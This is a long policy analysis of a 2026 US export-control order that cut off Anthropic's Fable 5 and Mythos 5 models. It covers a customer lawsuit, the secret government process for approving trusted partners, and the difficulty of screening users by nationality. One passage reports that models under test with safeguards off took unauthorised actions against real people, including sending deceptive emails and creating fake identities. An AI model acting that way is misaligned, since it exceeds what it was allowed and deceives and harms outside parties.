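Anthropic negotiated with Commerce instead of suing, even though it was already in court against the Pentagon. HSF Kramer thinks other companies should consider doing the same, because talks may bring faster and better results than litigation. Talks did bring Anthropic faster and better results, but they also meant that the company with the most at stake never asked a judge whether the order was legal.

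One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its software relied on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web, and argued that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension. It also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, MLex reports.

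The Canadian developers were important to the case because the order covered them directly. To sue, Legion had to show that the government had caused its injury. The government could have answered that Commerce never restricted American users and that Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everybody, but that answer wouldn't have worked for the staff in Canada.

Legion asked the court to vacate the order and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the case. The complaint argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (quoted in Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Legion cited ECRA, IEEPA and the APA. ECRA's exemption was an obvious obstacle to the APA claim, which Legion could have overcome only by persuading the judge that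 Commerce hadn't really been acting under ECRA.

Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to use a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this the most consequential part of the suit, because the doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's decision in February to strike down President Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion could have argued that the doctrine also applies to a power to withdraw AI models used by hundreds of millions of people. The government could reasonably have replied that Congress explicitly gave Commerce broad power over exports and that courts usually defer to the executive on national security. The doctrine seems strongest against the claim that remote use is an export, since Congress never clearly said so.

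No judge ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticisms of how Commerce ended the controls come from one side's lawyers. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion" but about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process.

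Legion might have been able to continue its case. A case normally ends when the plaintiff no longer has an injury for the court to fix, but courts make exceptions when the government stops doing something and remains free to start again, or when a restriction ends too quickly for a court to rule on it. Commerce had expressly kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, which would have helped Legion argue for the first exception. But Legion had regained access to the model, so it would have been paying lawyers mainly to establish a principle. Future customers will probably face the same choice if Commerce again lifts a restriction within weeks. Bernstein's case also ended without a final ruling for a similar reason, although it took years longer.

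### What Congress asked

The bipartisan House letter of 18 June contained twelve questions. Besides the factual basis for the order and the criteria for ending it, Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked Lutnick to list every legal power he was relying on. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 and, if it hadn't, what entitled it to skip those steps. (The members cited the wrong paragraph for this. The one they named tells the Secretary to consider country lists and end users, while the comment period is in the subsection on identifying technologies.)

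The members also asked for a timeline showing when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether officials asked for a voluntary pause, and whether they gave the company a chance to fix it. In the version that Rep. Liccardo's office published, the last question was whether Commerce had sent or planned to send similar letters to other developers, and whether it would consult the public before applying the control generally. The members requested a reply by 26 June and offered to hear classified material in private.

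Kessler publicly answered a few of these questions when he testified in July, including the one about interagency review. He declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward under the voluntary review scheme in the June executive order. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer doesn't follow the order's process, and that companies now know this. That makes the scheme sound much less voluntary, because a company that stays out of it can expect BIS to consider a letter.

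At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters. He can find out more about them than most critics can, because the chairman or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can demand any information that Commerce has obtained under ECRA. The act keeps licensing information from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest, but it doesn't let Commerce withhold information from Congress. Meeks should therefore be able to get whatever Anthropic or Amazon submitted under the act, though Commerce might dispute whether he can also demand the government's own analysis. The committee could publish confidential submissions only if the full committee decided that withholding them was contrary to the national interest.

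## How trusted partners are chosen

A trusted partner is an organisation that may use a restricted model before the general public, or instead of it. Until June 2026, American AI companies chose their own partners. By the end of that month, government officials were approving partners. The available information about how they do this comes from one executive order, parts of a letter, several leaks and an index of documents that the government refuses to release.

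### The companies' own schemes

Anthropic used Project Glasswing to decide who got access to its Mythos models, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Glasswing partners were supposed to use the model to find and fix software flaws.

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so the main protection against misuse was Anthropic's choice of partners. If Anthropic chose the wrong organisation, there was much less filtering to stop that organisation from using the model in an attack.

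A developer is in some ways well placed to choose trusted partners, because it knows what the model can do and already deals with many of the applicants. But it also wants to sell to them. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the political scientist Andrew Reddie (2026) writes that AI companies in general may have expertise that governments lack, but that their commercial incentives don't necessarily match public objectives.

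Anthropic and the White House had already clashed over one foreign organisation, reportedly a telecoms company, that had access to Mythos. They apparently had no agreed test for which ties to China should disqualify a partner, and the government settled the matter by threatening export controls.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before Commerce's first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In section 3, he gave several agencies 60 days to create a process for identifying models with dangerous hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for releasing them.

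Officials identify these models by running classified benchmarks of their "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was bad at hacking wouldn't qualify.

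Because the benchmarks are classified, a developer can't run them to see whether its model passes the threshold. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers of models with significant cyber abilities to expect that they will need to ask the government. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

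Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask for a decision on whether its model is covered while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. Trump said early access was meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

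In the order, the 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe them simply as a period before release. The public could wait much longer, because Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage can last. For example, a developer could give a model to the government on 1 September, to its partners on 1 October and to everyone else in November.

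Trump also didn't define "trusted partner" or say who decides if a developer and an official disagree about one. "Collaborate" could mean that officials suggest names and the developer chooses, or that the developer submits names and officials reject some. Later evidence suggests that the second is closer to what happens.

Section 2 shows more clearly which organisations Trump wanted to help. He told the Department of Homeland Security to make security tools easier to get, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The intended users include public authorities at every level and companies that run critical infrastructure. His examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which often can't afford much of a security team. But these organisations can't use the order to demand access, because it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

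Trump ended section 3 with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as a source of power to require licences, but they keep the powers they have under other laws, which Trump expressly preserved in section 5. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the disclaimer "does not speak to export controls", and thought that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them.

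Commerce then imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under ECRA, without relying on the order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime. That goes beyond the text of the order, but it fairly describes how things must look to a developer that watched Anthropic lose both models and later heard Kessler mention the "tools at our disposal".

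### The letter of 26 June

Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic on 26 June, two weeks after the first, although Mayer Brown's briefing says one week. According to Reddie, Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list isn't public, but Reddie says Semafor reported that the letter gave access to major American companies and government agencies.

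The June order never required a licence for Anthropic to serve an American bank's American staff in the United States. Legally, a listed bank gained access only for its foreign employees and probably its offices abroad. In practice it got the model back, because Anthropic had switched Mythos 5 off for everyone and was now restoring it to what its spokesperson called "the approved set of providers", Axios reported. Anthropic wasn't serving American companies that were not on the list, even though Commerce hadn't forbidden it to serve their American employees.

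Lutnick avoided much of the difficulty of screening people by nationality by exempting foreign employees, so that access depended on the employer. The passage Axios quotes doesn't distinguish between nationalities, so a Chinese engineer at a listed company could apparently use Mythos 5. British companies couldn't, even though their prime minister had asked for an exemption. Relying on employers is defensible if listed companies vet their staff and monitor their use of the model, as companies with sensitive systems often do. But it makes a place on the list very valuable, and neither Axios nor Reddie quotes any test for getting one.

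Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a listed company could lose its access. He could also adjust the licence requirement "should circumstances change".

Lutnick kept Fable 5 under the original restriction, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes sense if the two models depend on different kinds of protection. He could allow Mythos 5 if he trusted a limited number of users. Fable 5 was for the general public, so he would have had to trust its filters, which the government and Anthropic were still arguing about.

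The list lost its legal effect four days later, when Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic still limited Mythos 5 to American organisations at first, either out of its own caution or in deference to officials who had shown they could require a licence.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI ended up with a similar arrangement without an order. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

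The White House considered GPT-5.6's abilities similar to those of Mythos, and OpenAI accepted the limit as a step towards a public launch, according to The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* (2026). The partners appear to have been American, as the Foundation for American Innovation's essay, published the same day, describes them as a small set of US companies.

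Altman's remark is second-hand, but it is useful evidence because he was explaining the arrangement to his own employees. If he described it correctly, officials were making decisions about individual customers, which goes much further than asking a company to release a model slowly. Axios reported that OpenAI called government reviews of this kind unsustainable. A company that hopes to sell a model to thousands of businesses can't wait for an official to consider each one.

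OpenAI's informal arrangement could be harder for a customer to check than Anthropic's list. Annex A was a legal document, and Anthropic could tell a customer whether the customer was named in it. A company that didn't get GPT-5.6 in June had no comparable document to ask about, and might not have known whether the government had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it.

### Gold Eagle and the approval of partner lists

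On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump had called for in section 2 of his order. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with private companies. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle would take in reports of flaws, decide which were most urgent, coordinate the scans that verify them and help get them fixed. One aim is to reduce duplicate work, because dozens of companies with similar AI models may otherwise scan the same software and report the same flaw. The announcement does not cover who can use a model.

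That same week, CNBC reported that officials were also deciding who got access. Two people familiar with the matter said Anthropic and OpenAI now needed explicit government approval for their Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists, according to The Next Web. One source said Gold Eagle would have the White House choose which companies could use new models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies' participation is "voluntary".

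These statements don't quite contradict each other, because the official denied approving releases and the sources were talking about partners. The government supplied some evidence for the sources' version in October, when it had to produce an index of records it was withholding in a lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the entries. Twenty-eight of them are messages to AI laboratories, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. All are emails except one letter from Commerce, which may well be the letter of 26 June.

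The government said it withheld these messages because the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that Cairncross runs. So it seems that a developer usually submits a list of customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared. Altman described a very similar process to his staff.

But CNBC's source was probably wrong about Gold Eagle's role. The earliest message was sent 19 days before the clearinghouse was created, and the developers sent their lists to Cairncross's office, although Trump had assigned the Treasury to form the clearinghouse. Officials seem to have already been clearing partners and to have kept doing so after Gold Eagle was created.

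### The August framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August and explained it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at a White House meeting three days later. It planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Most public information about the framework therefore comes from anonymous people who attended the meeting or heard about it.

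According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the framework applies to closed models that are state-of-the-art and present national-security risks. Three people familiar with the policy told the reporters that it exempts open-weight models. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

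This test differs from the one in Trump's order, which is about hacking ability and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. A closed model that helped people build biological weapons would be a national-security risk even if it couldn't hack anything. The NSA's classified threshold may decide the matter in practice, with the rest only a loose description, but a developer outside the meeting can't tell whether that is so.

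The exemption for open-weight models has a practical reason, since a developer can't limit a model to selected partners once anyone can download it. But the developer could still give partners early access before publishing the weights, and the exemption seems to give up that option. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights don't know whether they may submit a model voluntarily. Some worry that customers will prefer closed models if those appear to have government approval.

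Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration have up to 30 days to review it. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The framework reportedly also limits access by the developer's own employees. If those limits apply to Americans, the voluntary framework is stricter here than the June order, which left Anthropic's American staff free to work on both models.

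None of these accounts contains a test for choosing partners.

### The attempt to get the text released

On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), the group also asked for the names of companies taking part or under consideration, the framework's legal basis, and similar information about Gold Eagle. It sued four agencies on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right separately urged the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026).

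The White House science office responded in mid-September with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that he learned little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

That month the two sides agreed on a shorter request. Protect Democracy now asked for the framework's text, the terms given to companies joining Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners and the records of legal authority. On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. Bot Mutiny reports that the office had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them.

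Seven of those pages are the framework, dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government argued that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also invoked a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and an exemption that covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The claim about deliberations looks weak, because the framework is a finished policy that officials have already explained to companies. Courts don't generally let an agency use that exemption to hide the rules it applies. The national-security claim will be much harder to defeat, since judges are reluctant to overrule the government on what should be classified.

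Another seven pages are a 24 May draft of an executive order on AI security. The government identified this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. Either officials had no separate legal analysis or they interpreted the request narrowly. The index has no entry for Gold Eagle's terms of participation, which Protect Democracy had also requested.

The other 46 pages are the messages about partners. The government withheld them partly as confidential commercial information, which is reasonable enough for customers' names, but a test for clearing customers would not reveal who they are. No entry in the index describes such a test, so if these records contain one, it is probably in the seven-page framework.

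The White House still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*. Two weeks later the government refused to release the records, which makes it unlikely that the framework will be published soon. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited a US government review of the model. That review was voluntary and expressly gave the government no power to require approval before release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). A developer can evidently use the review to reassure customers, but customers can't check what it involved because the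 benchmarks are classified and the framework is secret.

The phased release resembles OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, though companies also stagger releases for ordinary commercial and technical reasons. The dates in the index are slightly more informative. Officials sent their last message about partners two weeks after Astra's launch, so they were still clearing partners for some covered model in mid-September.

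### Allied governments

It isn't clear whether an allied government can be a trusted partner. When Axios asked the European Union and Britain in August, the EU gave no comment and Britain didn't reply. In October, Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

In practice, the British government has had access to some of the models as a tester. Nolan reports that AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July with important cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists AISI evaluations of that model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it. If the framework does restrict foreign governments, it evidently still allows at least one of them access.

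But AISI tests models partly to tell developers about their risks. Using Mythos 5 to search a government's own tax system for flaws is a different purpose, and nothing public suggests that Britain has been able to do this through the framework. Other allies have even less reason to expect such access, because few have an institute with AISI's experience or its relationship with American developers.

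The July tests may also have made officials warier of giving anyone access without safeguards. AISI had connected the models to the internet, and they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on the software site GitHub. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. A partner that uses such a model needs to be both trustworthy and able to contain it.

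### How a European grid operator would apply

Suppose the company that runs Denmark's high-voltage grid wants to use a new American model to look for flaws in its control software. Few foreign applicants would have a better case for access, because the company operates critical infrastructure in an allied country and wants the model for defence.

The operator would first have to find out whether the model is restricted. The NSA director decides this, and there is no public test because the threshold is classified. The operator can ask the developer, but the developer may know only what the director decided.

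Next, the operator would need somebody to apply to, but Trump's order has no application process for partners. Judging by the index, the operator would have to persuade the developer to include it in the customer list sent to the cyber director's office. The order sets no criteria for which customers a developer should put forward. A developer that wanted a quick answer might well favour customers it expected officials to clear, and after June those would be American.

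Officials would then have to decide whether a foreign company is eligible at all, and again there is no public test. The order's stated purpose of strengthening critical infrastructure doesn't exclude Denmark's. But Trump put his examples of hospitals, banks and utilities in a section headed "Upgrading American Systems for Advanced AI", and the known partners in June were American. Officials would probably refuse the operator. It could reply that European and American utilities use some of the same control software, so finding a flaw in Copenhagen might also protect a utility in Ohio.

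If foreign companies are eligible, officials would presumably look at who owns this one. China's State Grid has minority stakes in several European grid companies. Such a stake probably wouldn't matter under BIS's November chip rule, which is based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. There is no public ownership test for trusted partners. Judging by the argument over the telecoms company, officials may object to Chinese ties that a developer is willing to accept.

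The operator would also need to know which of its people could use the model. Lutnick's June letter covered the foreign employees of listed organisations, and similar wording would cover the operator's Danish staff. But grid operators often depend on engineers employed by the company that supplied their control system, and there is no public test for whether such contractors could use the model.

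The government can keep the model for up to 30 days before partners get it, but the order sets no time limit for clearing a partner, and no other deadline is public. The operator would be better off in this respect if Commerce formally required a licence, because BIS's 30-day target and its duty to explain a refusal would then apply. Under the voluntary scheme, the operator has no enforceable right to a decision, a reason or an appeal.

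If officials cleared the operator, they might later remove it, as Lutnick could have done with any organisation on his June list. There is no public test for removal either. The operator would therefore be unwise to rely on the model without a backup, and it might end up using a Chinese model to search for weaknesses in a NATO country's power grid. One obvious backup since November has been China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download and which performs about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests.

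## Screening users by nationality and location

A list of trusted partners can work for a model with a few hundred customers, but Fable 5 was on general sale, and Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. To obey an order about foreign persons without shutting the model down, the company would have had to identify which users were foreign persons, a legal status that people don't normally have to state when they sign up for a chatbot.

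### Location, billing address and citizenship

A provider can usually see roughly where a user is connecting from, and a paying user's card comes with a billing address, but neither shows citizenship. A Texan who opens Fable 5 on holiday in Lisbon appears to be in Portugal, but her card has a Dallas address and she isn't a foreign person. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa is a foreign person, although his connection and card are both Californian. His Chinese neighbour isn't a foreign person, because he has a green card, but Anthropic would see no difference between the two men.

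The June letter restricted the models by territory as well as by citizenship, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, so Anthropic also had to consider where US citizens were using them.

Identity documents often don't show whether someone may use the model. In most states a driver's licence doesn't show citizenship, and foreigners staying on a visa can get one, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. An American passport would prove citizenship, but many Americans don't have one. Someone with a foreign passport may still be allowed to use the model, because they may also have a green card or refugee status. The provider would have to ask everyone for a passport or immigration papers, because even Americans would have to prove that they may use the model.

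A rule that treats countries differently requires still more information. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the separate US arms export rules count every citizenship the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An Iranian who became a French citizen would count as French under the BIS rules, but as both Iranian and French under the arms export rules. When the answer is unclear, BIS looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. A provider can't do this for everyone who opens an account, as an official can for one engineer.

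### Company accounts, resellers and products built on a model

Company accounts are harder to screen by nationality than individual accounts, which each belong to one person. When an American bank buys 5,000 seats, the customer is an American company, but the users may include Indian, German and Brazilian nationals. Anthropic doesn't know the users' nationalities, although the bank does.

Requests often reach a model without anyone logging in. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that compliance also has to cover programs that call the model automatically, tools with the model built in, and AI agents. For example, a salesperson in Manila might click "summarise" in her company's sales software, which sends the request to Anthropic through a server in Ohio. Anthropic would see only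 the American customer's server. The firm adds that some products switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could give its foreign staff access to a restricted model without deciding to.

Some customers buy access through a cloud reseller, which may know more about them than the model's developer does. Amazon, for example, sells access to Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service. OpenAI has warned that it may limit its more permissive cybersecurity models on other companies' platforms because it has less direct visibility into who is using them and why, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

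A provider could require its resellers and business customers to check and vouch for their own users. This would be a sensible way to divide the work, but each reseller and customer would need new contracts and software, which would take more than a few hours to arrange.

### What a small error rate means

If a provider has 100 million users, 30% of whom are foreign persons, a check that is right 99% of the time for both groups would let through 300,000 foreign persons and block 700,000 eligible users. To let through fewer than 1,000 foreign persons, the check would have to catch more than 99.996% of them. The provider could get closer by refusing every doubtful case, but it would then block many more eligible users.

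These averages also make the check look more effective than it would be against a foreign intelligence service. Most of the 300,000 would be harmless people whom the system had misclassified. An intelligence service would try to get through using borrowed identities or a front company, so its chances would be much better than one in a hundred.

If access is an export, which is disputed, each of those 300,000 people could represent at least one violation. The basic maximum civil penalty, adjusted for inflation, is $374,474 per violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. That figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because a government shutdown prevented the usual adjustment for 2026, according to the White House budget office memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. At that rate, the maximum penalty for 300,000 violations would be about $112 billion.

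A provider could be liable without being at fault. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* forbids any transaction contrary to the regulations or to an order under them, and this prohibition doesn't mention knowledge or intent. Criminal penalties require wilfulness. FedEx challenged BIS's use of strict liability (liability without fault) against companies that unknowingly help someone else break the rules. It lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), although the court considered only whether BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. The case should worry cloud resellers in particular, since their position resembles a courier's when carrying other people's parcels.

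FedEx's settlement with BIS also gives a more realistic idea of the fines. BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations, alleging that its software failed to flag recipients on a government blacklist unless their names matched exactly, even when the addresses were the same. FedEx settled for $500,000, or about $9,400 per alleged violation. At that rate, 300,000 violations would cost $2.8 billion.

Even this is probably too high for a provider that had tried hard to comply. BIS considers culpability when it sets a penalty, and under its guidelines it may respond to isolated, good-faith or merely careless violations with a warning letter or no action. Reporting one's own violations also helps. But BIS doesn't have to be lenient, and the regulations don't set an error rate below which a provider is protected. A provider that had measured its check's error rate would also know that foreign persons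 were getting through, and prosecutors could use that knowledge as evidence of wilfulness.

### Why Anthropic shut off everyone

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, although Commerce hadn't ordered a general shutdown. In its statement that night, the company said only that it had to do this "to ensure compliance". S&P Global attributes the decision to the difficulty of telling American users from foreign ones at scale.

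Under the export rules, Anthropic could face penalties for every foreign person it let in, but not for blocking Americans. Blocking Americans could lose it revenue and goodwill, but on 12 June it had a few hours to act, an angry administration to deal with and no system for checking citizenship. Closing the models to everyone was the only way to be sure that no foreign person had access.

Some people speculated that Anthropic could use its new identity checks to bring Fable 5 back for Americans. The company had announced the checks in April, well before the order, and they weren't designed to establish citizenship. An Anthropic engineer said they applied to "a small subset of users" and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos, Gizmodo reported.

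Mythos 5 is a harder case, because Anthropic had only a few partners for it and knew who they were. It could have asked each one to keep foreign employees away from the model. Instead it waited for Lutnick's second letter, which approved particular organisations and exempted their foreign staff. The approval may have mattered more to Anthropic than the exemption.

### How developers check users now

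Developers already restricted access before the order, mostly based on where a customer is and who owns it. Anthropic doesn't offer its commercial services to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, RTÉ reported in 2025. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

A Chinese company can get around a country list by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that this was happening, and barred organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The ban includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a parent company to share data or cooperate with intelligence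 services, regardless of what the people working there want. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic's ownership rule covers a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary, which a rule about foreign persons would not. But it depends on Anthropic finding out who owns a customer, and owners can use intermediaries to hide their ownership.

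Anthropic added identity checks more recently. It asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, including driver's licences, so the check can tie an account to a real person without showing whether that person is American. Honest users can fail because of a blurry photo or an expired document, but they get several attempts and can then ask Anthropic to review the case.

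An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic says it can view them there when it needs to, such as for an appeal, but doesn't copy them or train models on them. Some users were still unhappy. Gizmodo reports that earlier in the year, researchers had found Persona checking people's biometric data against government watchlists, and the chat service Discord dropped its plans to use the company.

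Developers also require customers to apply for access for cyber and biology work. Anthropic has a verification programme for each field (Liu, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*) and limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). In the cyber programme, an organisation applies once and its administrators then decide which employees get access (Anthropic, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*). Independent researchers apply as individuals. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days, whereas the government has no deadline for clearing trusted partners.

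Approval also depends on what the customer will do. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, an organisation may by default use the programme only for internal work, such as securing its own code. External work needs a separate application. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It is preparing an option for eligible organisations to keep that data in cloud storage they control.

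OpenAI's Daybreak programme works similarly. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can help strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a credential stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI returns those who don't to the ordinary level of access. The passkey guards against somebody else later using a verified person's account, which no identity check can prevent.

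### Nationality compared with other tests

A government could write its rule around any of the facts that developers already check. Each would stop a different set of people.

| Rule based on | Whom it stops | Whom it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | A Danish banker; a Chinese student in Boston | An American working for a foreign spy service; a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary | High: everyone shows citizenship or immigration papers |
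| Country of residence | Anyone living in China, even an American | A Russian officer living in Dubai; people who disguise their location | Low: mostly data the provider already has |
| Company headquarters or ownership | A Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere | Individuals; front companies with hidden owners | Low for individuals, but companies must reveal their owners |
| Intended use | Criminals and spies of any nationality, if their purpose shows | People who lie convincingly or whose work looks ordinary | High: the provider may have to keep and inspect users' requests |

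Nationality is a poor criterion for screening users because it requires the most intrusive documents from the largest number of people, and most of those it excludes pose no threat. However, nationality is harder to change than an address. Screening by nationality also fits existing law on deemed exports, which matters more for someone who will handle a developer's secrets for years than for someone who uses a model for help with a spreadsheet.

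Residence is the easiest test to apply, and is good enough to keep out people who aren't trying very hard. Headquarters and ownership are better tests for companies, and BIS chose headquarters for its November chip rule. But none of these tests does much to stop a capable intelligence service or a laboratory that distils a model through false accounts. Intended use is most closely tied to the actual danger, but a provider can judge it properly only by asking customers to explain it and then monitoring what they do. That intrusion seems reasonable for the few customers who want a model with reduced cyber safeguards, but it would be much harder to justify for 100 million people.

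A government could apply residence and ownership rules to everyone and also require an application to use the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI do roughly this. Some adversaries would still get through, but the government wouldn't have to turn away legitimate foreign users such as a Danish banker.

### Foreign staff inside the laboratories

Employees are much easier to check than users, because a developer knows who they are and has already seen proof that they may work in the United States. For many work visas, the employer must also certify on the petition whether the job will require a deemed-export licence, according to *Deemed Export*, a guide from the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation. BIS regulates what a developer shows its foreign employees, but not the hiring itself.

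Applying for a licence is slow work for the employer. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) allows only one person per application, so a laboratory with 300 affected researchers would have to file 300 applications. Each must include the person's passport, visa and work authorisation, and a résumé that covers any military service and explains any gaps. The employer must also describe the technology, what the person will do with it and where. Finally, it submits a technology control plan explaining how it will keep the person and other foreign staff from accessing anything the licence doesn't cover.

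BIS's policy is to approve these applications if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts its conditions. The employee must promise in writing to get any permission the regulations require before passing the technology on. The employer reports every year on the employee's job and immigration status. The approval lasts only while the employee's visa and work authorisation are valid.

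This system suits a chip company that hires an engineer to work on one kind of equipment for several years, but it would have been a poor fit for Anthropic in June. Applicants give the technology's classification under the export rules, whereas Lutnick had restricted two models by name. Anthropic would also have had to apply for all its foreign staff at once. It isn't clear whether BIS would have followed its usual policy of approving foreign staff or the presumption of denial in the military-intelligence section that Lutnick cited.

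In the four days between Lutnick's second letter and the end of the controls, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could work on the version with fewer safeguards but still needed a licence to work on the version with more.

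## What the sudden cut-off cost

Many of the claims about the cost of the June order date from its first week, before anyone could have measured much, and many came from people with a stake in the answer. The few measurements published since cover sales and usage, and they suggest that Anthropic had a bad June and recovered quickly.

### Customers

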